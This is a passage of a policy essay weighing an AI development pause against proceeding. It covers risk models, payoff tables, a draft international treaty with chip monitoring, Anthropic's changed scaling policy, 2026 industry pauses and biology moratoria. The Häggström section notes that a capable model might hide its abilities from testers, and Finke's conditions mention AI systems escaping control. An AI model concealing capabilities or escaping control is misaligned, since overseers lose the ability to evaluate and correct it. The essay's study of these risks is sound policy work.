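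He also tests what happens if the yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. In the scenario where AGI already exists and the risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it is 14.9 years.

However, Bostrom gives no estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is, and he assumes in his main tables that it doesn't happen. A defender could reasonably say that research on ageing has made slow progress and that very few people choose to preserve their brains, but AI might speed up the research well before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom himself says the breakthrough could come from weaker AI or specialised applications.

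The chance of success that medical research needs to justify delaying superintelligence depends on how fast safety research is progressing. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence now is 20%, and the world instead spends ten years on medical research, launching only if that fails. At today's death rate, about 7% of people would die in the meantime. If safety research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk would fall to 7% after ten years. That would improve the survivors' chances enough to justify the wait even if the medical research failed.

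If safety research removed only 1% of the risk each year, the risk would still be 18% after ten years. The wait would then be worthwhile only if the safer route had at least a 24% chance of providing equally long lives within that time. Medicine alone might not offer that chance. A developer that rejects the safer route therefore needs to show that both medical research and safety research are likely to be slow. The number of people who die each day is not enough to show this.

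## The case for a pause or an agreement first

A developer that waits ten years for safety research can still build the technology afterwards, but if it builds now and the technology kills everyone, nobody will be left to try a pause or an agreement. This is the main argument for attempting one of those first.

### A mistake that people can correct

If a government restricts a technology that is in fact safe, people lose the benefits for as long as the restriction lasts, but the government can review its decision every year. If it allows a technology that then causes extinction, it cannot correct the mistake. Someone who thought these two mistakes equally likely would still have good reason to risk a needless delay.

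The argument for pausing or negotiating first needs only an ordinary comparison of outcomes, not a special rule for irreversible harm. The comparison must count everything that extinction would end and include the quasi-option value of being able to decide again later.

Deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and a developer that loses its lead may be unable to regain it, so the case for pausing depends on scale as well as reversibility. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, equal to more than 130 years of deaths at Carlsmith's figure of about 60 million a year, and nobody would live after them. Delay can be the worse choice for a gene therapy that might harm some of its patients, because doctors can stop using the therapy if it turns out badly, while the deaths of patients who waited for it are permanent.

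### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom made a much stronger case for delay in his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*. He imagined that humanity might spread to other galaxies, which could support vastly more people than Earth can. Each year of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives, because stars burn fuel that nobody is there to use. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. For a utilitarian, he concluded, lowering existential risk (the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

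The best delays in his 2026 models are far shorter because the models count only people alive today, who would not live through a million-year delay. If 0.75% of them die each year, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only a year or two to them.

The two papers don't contradict each other, but anyone who uses the later results to reject a long pause has to explain why future generations shouldn't count. Carlsmith thinks ignoring them here would be a "morally glaring omission". One possible explanation is that never existing doesn't harm anyone, though many people who accept this still think human extinction would be a great loss.

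However, the 2003 figure doesn't support a pause of anything like 10 million years, because humanity would still face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers while it waited. If these dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, as Carlsmith estimates, reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about ten years, even for someone who cares only about the distant future. A utilitarian who accepts the 2003 argument should want to maximize humanity's chance of surviving all dangers, and a long pause can lower that chance.

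Carlsmith therefore criticises people who would keep restrictions in place even if the risk from AI were 1% or less, without asking how fast it was falling. If a 1% risk fell by a tenth in a year, the reduction of 0.1 percentage points would only just match the other dangers faced during that year. A 20% risk falling at the same rate would drop by two points in the first year, so waiting would clearly be worthwhile.

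The estimate of 0.1% could be wrong in either direction. Weaker AI systems might make it easier to create biological weapons, which would make each year of waiting more dangerous. The same systems might also help people defend against such weapons, and Carlsmith doubts that superintelligence would immediately end the other dangers. He expects that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would still delay superintelligence for several years.

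### Risking everyone

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues for restraint without appealing to future generations. He considers that appeal unnecessary when AI might kill everyone alive within a few years.

Häggström asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release OpenAI's GPT-5 model. He accepts that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he argues that eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, that nobody could calculate the risk reliably, and that, unlike the driver, Altman had not asked the people he would put at risk.

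The taxi is an easier case than AI because a taxi that waits is sure to cross safely once the bridge comes down. An AI developer that waits may find that its technology is no safer afterwards, or that a rival has gone ahead. Häggström treats the thought that somebody else will do it anyway as an explanation of why companies race, not as an excuse.

Häggström is more persuasive about how risks add up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continuing AI development their "Faust parameter", and he puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, and the risks were independent, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. The risks probably aren't independent, since a long run of harmless releases is some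 evidence that the risk was lower. But that evidence is weaker if the next model is much more capable. A developer that defends each step as a small risk should therefore estimate the risk of the whole series.

Häggström also puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. He doesn't think their current tests can show this, because no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will face, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. This burden of proof is close to the one Lango places on people who want to use force. If no test could meet it, though, the result would be the permanent pause that Bostrom warns about.

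### Whether rivals would hold back

Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back if the other does too. Many people think restraint is pointless because rivals will carry on, and he says they often picture the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A few invented payoffs added to his example illustrate the difference.

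Suppose your country values a future that it leads at 1, a future that its rival leads at 0.5, a shared one at 0.75 and extinction at 0. Keep Carlsmith's extinction risks of 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does. Suppose also that each has an even chance of winning if both race, and that the risk is still 40% if both hold back. These are your country's expected payoffs:

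| Risk is 40% if both hold back | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Racing is better in both columns. If the rival sees its choice the same way, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 0.35 although each could have had 0.45.

Now suppose that holding back together lowers the risk to 10%, which is Carlsmith's figure:

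| Risk is 10% if both hold back | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your country now does better by matching the rival's choice, as in a stag hunt. With these payoffs, holding back is better if the rival is at least 46% likely to hold back too.

The tables differ only in how much safer the technology becomes when nobody hurries. So a dispute about incentives may really be about safety research. If more time would make AI much safer, even a selfish country has a reason to keep an agreement that its rival is keeping.

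Carlsmith mentions a third possibility, that a second project adds to the danger. If each project could independently cause extinction, the chance of survival would be only 20% when both countries raced. If the rival raced, racing would then be worth about 0.15 to your country and holding back 0.20, so your country should hold back whatever the rival did.

In the first table, each government would gain by cheating, so the governments need penalties to deter it. In the second, they mainly need evidence that the other side is holding back, which inspectors could provide.

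### What an agreement would contain

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the most detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They drafted a treaty led by the United States and China and want it to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

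The treaty would mainly limit the amount of computation used to train AI systems, measured in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetical steps. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover models of a size that companies were already training in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

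Under the treaty, states would also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban, but they think the treaty would fail without it. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year, so a fixed limit on computation would soon allow dangerous systems.

Some advocates of a pause would stop training, not just release, because a dangerous system is harder to control once it exists. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) add in *Automation and its Discontents* that if governments banned only the deployment of AI, investors could keep funding more powerful systems and press for an end to the ban. The risk might then jump when the ban ended, because people would suddenly start using systems that nobody had tried in the real world. Bostrom's plan to build quickly and pause before deployment carries the same risk.

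Inspectors would check compliance mainly by monitoring computer chips. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. A forbidden training run would take about two years on 16 of these chips, but less than three hours on 100,000. Governments would use sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informers to look for hidden chips. They would start monitoring the largest data centres on the first day and take two years to register the smallest groups of chips. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored training run in writing.

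Research is harder to monitor than chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. Governments would monitor it by interviewing these people, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers.

If a state broke the rules, others could impose sanctions and eventually sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The draft treaty says such attacks "should be used as a last resort", after economic pressure and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. The alternative to a dangerous technology therefore includes a dangerous action. The exception could matter more than the rule, since a government that feared a secret project might well call it an emergency. A comparison between the treaty and proceeding should therefore include war among the harms that could follow if the treaty failed.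 Carlsmith notes that a war between great powers could threaten humanity's whole future.

Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could work toward the treaty in stages. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration and exchange some information. They would then set up secure communication channels, confidentially report their most important AI systems to each other, and give notice of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The treaty would take effect only after that.

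The early stages matter for the last-resort condition because a government loses little if they fail. If it exchanges information for a year and then fails to agree on limits, it can carry on much as before. Under the narrowed try-first rule, it would have to attempt these stages even if it thought the full treaty unlikely.

### What could defeat an agreement

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. They also list technical ways it could fail. A country outside the treaty might build superintelligence, or a member might do so in secret. Somebody might invent a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. They estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might decide that ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves was the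 smaller risk.

To gauge how long a pause could hold, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued while the leader paused, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on it and had fewer chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

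He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building a world-ending system, but he is much less hopeful about decades. He thinks a shorter pause could still achieve a lot, because he expects the first years of extra safety research to be the most valuable. Evidence that a treaty couldn't last 30 years therefore doesn't show that a three-year pause would fail.

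Making sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms would require surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". He worries more broadly that restraint would concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can stop a project without controlling the technology, just as the American aviation authority can ground aircraft without building any. But rival states have no neutral regulator they trust, so the same governments could end up with the power both to build AI and to stop others from building it.

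The draft treaty would give the United States and China more power than other members. At first, only those two countries would sit on its governing council, and each would have a veto. Other members would accept inspections and the threat of attack without having a vote. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a good argument against having no restrictions, but it is less convincing against national regulation, which could also restrain those companies without giving two governments so much power over everyone else.

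Carlsmith thinks national regulation is the more achievable form of restraint. Companies would have to persuade an independent body that their next system was safe before they built it, but they could still compete and keep their methods secret. National regulation wouldn't restrain foreign rivals, though, so it may gain only as much time as the country's lead allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

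### When the restrictions would end

The argument from irreversibility assumes that people can start the project later, so an agreement has to leave that option open. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes two kinds of rule for this. A relaxation condition sets when the parties will loosen a restriction, for example by raising the limit on training. A termination condition sets when the whole agreement ends. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the treaty altogether. They mostly cover how a single state may leave.

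An agreement with neither kind of condition gives up the technology's benefits instead of postponing them, so it is closer to abandoning the project than to pausing it. Supporters of a permanent ban therefore can't defend it by saying that people can always start later, and a developer can't dismiss a five-year pause by pointing out how much a permanent ban would lose.

The draft treaty falls between a pause and a ban. It has no end date, but Scher and colleagues intend it to end once the danger has passed. They suggest some signs of this, including a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend and a consensus that its methods work, but they leave the details open. The governing council could act only if both its members, the United States and China, agreed, so either could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

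A better condition is hard to write. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If the parties instead waited for a period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause one, and the good record of limited systems wouldn't show that stronger ones were safe.

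Finke thinks progress in safety research and in society's preparations would be the most accurate sign of when to lift restrictions, but the parties would find it harder to verify. In one project he describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted the restrictions too soon.

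Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing its restrictions, covering catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI systems that escape control. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. The draft treaty would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

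The notice periods differ because they guard against different failures. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up while members were still bound, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. Scher and colleagues worry that one departure would set off a new race. A short notice period makes it easier for members to respond to an outsider, but also for one of them to break away.

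The proposals also differ over what happens if nobody can agree whether AI has become safe. In Finke's version the restrictions eventually end, and in the draft treaty they continue. If the remaining risk is large and research is still lowering it, ending the restrictions by default seems the worse mistake, because nobody could undo the result. But a treaty that continues by default could outlast the danger, and people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured.

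Carlsmith prefers a series of safety standards, one for each new level of capability, to a single decision to resume. Developers could then move forward in steps, without anyone having to certify superintelligence as safe years in advance. The parties could adjust the standards if secret projects were catching up. Somebody would still have to judge whether each system met its standard, and rival governments might not trust the same judge.

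Many AI companies already publish conditions that a model must meet before release. Finke asks them to work out which conditions would be enough for development to continue under an international agreement. A company that fears a pause would be permanent could start now by publishing what evidence it thinks should be enough to lift one.

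## Whose alternatives count

A company can publish its own conditions for lifting a pause, but it can't bring about a joint pause by itself. The leading developers could agree to one together, so continuing can be a last resort for each of them but not for the group.

Suppose four equally careful companies are racing to build a technology, and the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If one company dropped out, the other three would carry on and the risk would still be 20%. The company would also lose its income and its influence over the others, so on the comparative reading it does better to continue. But if all four paused for safety research, the risk would fall to 5%. The companies therefore have an alternative together, even though none of them would reduce the risk by stopping alone.

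The joint pause matters even to a company that considers only its own options. The company can't bring about the pause alone, but while it builds, it can publicly offer to stop if the others do. Suppose this offer raises the chance of a joint pause by two percentage points and so lowers the risk of catastrophe by an average of 0.3 percentage points. With eight billion people at risk, that means 24 million fewer expected deaths. Building silently is therefore not a last resort for any of the four companies, unless making the offer would cause similar harm.

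### The replacement argument

The case for continuing is stronger if some companies are more careful than others. The argument is that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one will take its place, and the world will get the same technology with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, similarly argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

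The argument for proceeding depends on a rival carrying on if the careful developer stops. Suppose the careful developer's project has a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's has a 15% risk. If the rival is certain to build the technology, the careful developer lowers the risk by building it first. If the rival is only 60% likely to build it, stopping is safer, because the risk is then 9% (60% of 15%).

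The rival also has to be close behind. Suppose published safety research reduces the risk from the rival's project by a fifth each year. If the rival would finish six months after the careful developer, its project still carries a risk of about 13%. If it would finish two years after, the risk falls below 10%, so the careful developer should stop and give the research time to reduce the risk.

Building the technology first reduces the total risk only if it also stops the rival's project or makes it safer. If both companies build the technology and each could cause a separate catastrophe, the total risk is 23.5%, compared with 15% if only the rival builds it.

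Finally, the careful developer's own work must not speed up the rival. If competition from the developer and its published methods bring the rival's project forward by a year, everyone loses a year of safety research, whoever finishes first.

There is good evidence that AI developers have close rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model.

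Showing that the rival is more dangerous is harder. Anthropic argues that if authoritarian governments took the lead, the best models would enable large-scale automated repression. That is a serious reason to worry about who wins, but it doesn't show that a Chinese company would be more likely to lose control of its system. Each American company can believe that it is the careful one, but they can't all be right. Amodei wrote that incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

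The claim that the careful developer doesn't speed up its rivals looks weakest. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", but accepts this because a leading company can do more to raise safety standards elsewhere, for example when other companies copy a practice that is helping Anthropic recruit. He adds in a note that a company can still do this to some extent without being in the lead. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which isn't worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. To answer him, Anthropic would have to show that its influence on safety outweighs the time everyone loses because the field moves faster.

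Some reasons for stopping don't depend on whether a rival would build the technology instead. Carlsmith says a developer might drop out because it refuses to destroy humanity itself, even if someone else will do it anyway, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. OpenAI comes close to the first position. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. Taken literally, this commits OpenAI to stopping if going ahead would mean surrendering that control, even if a rival would continue.

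### What a developer still owes

The replacement argument can at most excuse a developer from stopping alone. It is no reason to avoid a joint pause, since nobody would take the developer's place. A developer that relies on the argument should therefore help make a joint pause possible, for example by funding research on verification or supporting laws that would bind both it and its rivals.

Removing legal obstacles could also help. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety. The problem is most serious for a coordinated pause, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back their most profitable products. The article calls for policymakers to protect such cooperation more clearly. A developer that cites legal risk as its reason for not coordinating should at least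 ask for that protection.

A developer should also publicly state the terms on which it would stop, because rivals can't accept an offer without knowing its terms. Lawfare quotes a conditional offer from Anthropic: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is more than most companies have offered. But "we expect" is a prediction and not quite a promise, and in that sentence Anthropic doesn't name the other developers or specify what would count as verification.

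The number of rivals that must join also matters. If an offer depends on five rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is 33%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a sceptical software developer, calls Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse. Anthropic could respond by naming the few companies whose restraint it considers essential. It could also propose a date for them all to stop, since none will stop if each waits for the others to go first.

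Amodei calls pausing undesirable as well as infeasible, which makes it harder to interpret his company's statement that it expects to pause if others do. Perhaps he objects only to long pauses, or to pauses that leave out China. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, the remaining obstacle is getting the others to join; otherwise, the replacement argument isn't his real reason for continuing.

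The developer must not close off the joint option either. It could do so by lobbying against any rule that would bind the whole industry, irrevocably releasing a dangerous model for anyone to copy, or persuading governments that rivals will never cooperate. Carlsmith warns that this kind of prediction can fulfil itself. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said the argument that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down was "absolutely correct", but he then looked for a way to restrain the risks and stay ahead. A developer that repeats only the argument about China makes an agreement less likely.

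### Creating one's own emergency

Developers who say the race leaves them no choice have often helped to create it. International law has a rule for a similar situation. A state that breaks an international obligation can sometimes plead necessity, arguing that it had to do so to protect something essential. This plea is separate from the necessity condition in self-defence and, as the ICRC's *Necessity defence* notes, from military necessity in the law of war.

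Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the conditions for pleading necessity. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and the articles are not a treaty. The state's act must be "the only way" to protect one of its essential interests from a serious and imminent danger. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state can't plead necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

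Suppose a state removes the dykes that protect its towns. When the river rises, the state saves the towns by diverting the water onto its neighbour's farmland, which a treaty forbids. By then this may be the only way to save them, but the state helped cause the emergency, so it can't plead necessity. Without this rule, a state could escape its obligations by making them impossible to keep. A developer could similarly speed up a race this year, then next year cite the race's speed as its reason for continuing.

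According to the commission's commentary, a state's contribution must be substantial, not merely incidental, for the bar to apply. The leading AI developers as a group clearly meet this standard, because their actions make up the race. It is less clear that any one of them does. Anthropic can say that OpenAI and Google were already building advanced AI when it was founded, and a small company that joined last year has an even stronger case. But a company can't easily call its contribution incidental if it has spent years at the front of the race and its chief executive admits that its presence there accelerates the field.

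The commentary also says that an act isn't "the only way" if cooperation with other states, or through international organisations, would have worked instead. So a state can't establish necessity just by showing that it had no good unilateral option. A developer makes the same mistake of ignoring cooperation when it compares building only with stopping unilaterally.

The condition about the international community is also hard to meet, because a project that might kill everyone puts an essential interest of every state at risk, including states that are not in the race.

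Article 25 applies to states, not companies, so here it is only a model. It also determines only whether a state has an excuse, not what the state should do next. Diverting the river onto empty fields may still be better than letting thousands of people drown, but the state has broken the treaty and has to answer for it. A developer that helped to create a race might likewise do more harm by dropping out than by staying in. It still can't claim to be an innocent party with no choice, and it has a greater duty than a latecomer to help end the race. This fits Childress's view that people who rightly override a duty still have to explain themselves and make amends.

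### Anthropic changes its pledge

Anthropic relied on the replacement argument when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The original 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that this commitment "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety measures.

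In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause while its rivals continued. The new policy largely settles this, because Anthropic writes there that its earlier commitments applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The reason it gives is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could get together. But Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast about its rivals.

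In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

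That last reason supports a pause under the old policy, which required the company to stop if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. It justifies dropping the requirement only if stopping while others continued would make things worse, so it too depends on the replacement argument.

An appendix to the new policy states when Anthropic would still delay. It would delay as needed if it had, or would soon have, a highly capable model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. That delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Given strong evidence that all competitors with such models could make a strong case for safety, Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy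 at similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but wouldn't necessarily delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on competitors.

These terms don't commit Anthropic to any delay in a close race against careless rivals, where the replacement argument is strongest but the danger may also be greatest. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is good enough, and admits it will often have too little information to tell. A rival that wanted Anthropic to slow down would therefore have to prove its own safety first. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the company for basically giving up on hard commitments, but credited it for admitting this instead of quietly breaking them.

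Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its old policy. This is some evidence that rivals will copy a company that moves first, but a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping work. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before anyone could see whether rivals would follow an actual pause.

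### Pledges and pauses in autumn 2026

Employees of AI companies raised the issue in a July letter on pacing, two months before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the essay, he made one unilateral commitment, to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic much like an employee's. He left limits on the speed of progress to coordination among companies and governments.

Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also expressed support, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

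A company that takes a fairly easy step on its own can get a rival to promise the same, but keeping the promise is harder. Mowshowitz wrote in December that the companies were doing good things with their evaluators but not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Both companies also paused some of their work. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. Anthropic had also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. According to UA.News' *OpenAI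 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

These pauses show that a company can sometimes pause alone despite competition. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale less than two weeks before it announced the delay. Tech Trenches reports that its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds were buying them for another reason. A longer pause would be a harder test. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and Amodei has said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months.

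The pauses are also weak evidence of whether rivals would follow. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call, but Google kept releasing models. Anthropic delayed after OpenAI did, but Amodei attributed the delay to his own company's security and alignment needs. Neither company made its pause depend on what the other did, so nobody has yet tested a conditional pause.

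Outsiders can't easily check what happened either. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew when it originally planned to start training and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay was probably real, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share sale documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But this doesn't show how much the delay reduced the risk.

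By the end of November both companies were asking for joint limits. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei wants a law instead, because he doesn't think companies can regulate themselves adequately.

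Amodei's proposal shows unusually clearly how much further a company would go if all its competitors had to do the same. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and that period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Even without a law, Anthropic could promise to adopt the longer period as soon as a few named rivals did, with the evaluators inside each company confirming the dates.

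## How pauses and agreements have fared

Nobody has yet tested a conditional pause in AI, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. Since 1945, people have tried several times to stop or limit dangerous work in biology and nuclear physics, with very different results.

### Biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment on this "recombinant" DNA. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability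 to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments and a few experiments still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976.

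Nobody inspected laboratories during the halt, but no violation is known. Few laboratories could do the work, their scientists mostly knew one another, and anyone who carried on would have had trouble publishing the results. A laboratory that stopped while a competitor continued would have lost only a few months and perhaps a discovery.

The halt's benefit is harder to judge, because later research suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared. The case is good evidence that competing scientists will stop briefly for a definite purpose. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop for years, or that governments would stop. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their own government was setting up a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

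Berg signed another call for a halt 45 years later. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, hoping to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born the next year. In March 2019, Berg and 17 others, including two pioneers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, asked countries to adopt a moratorium of perhaps five years on starting pregnancies with edited embryos.

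Governments never agreed to a global moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos, but many countries already banned them. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted them. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced a plan to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but didn't go ahead after the health ministry called it premature. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another birth, though at least two American start-ups were openly working towards embryo editing.

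No international body checks any of this. He Jiankui's experiment became public because a journalist found his clinical trial records and because he wanted credit for it, so a more secretive clinic might well have kept its work hidden. But one clinic's cheating would mainly harm the children it edited and their descendants. It wouldn't force other clinics to follow, so restraint is much easier to keep up than in a race.

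### A government that stopped paying

In 2014 a laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and another sent out a flu sample that it had accidentally contaminated with a deadly bird flu. That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. It lasted just over three years, until the health department introduced a system for reviewing such projects in December 2017.

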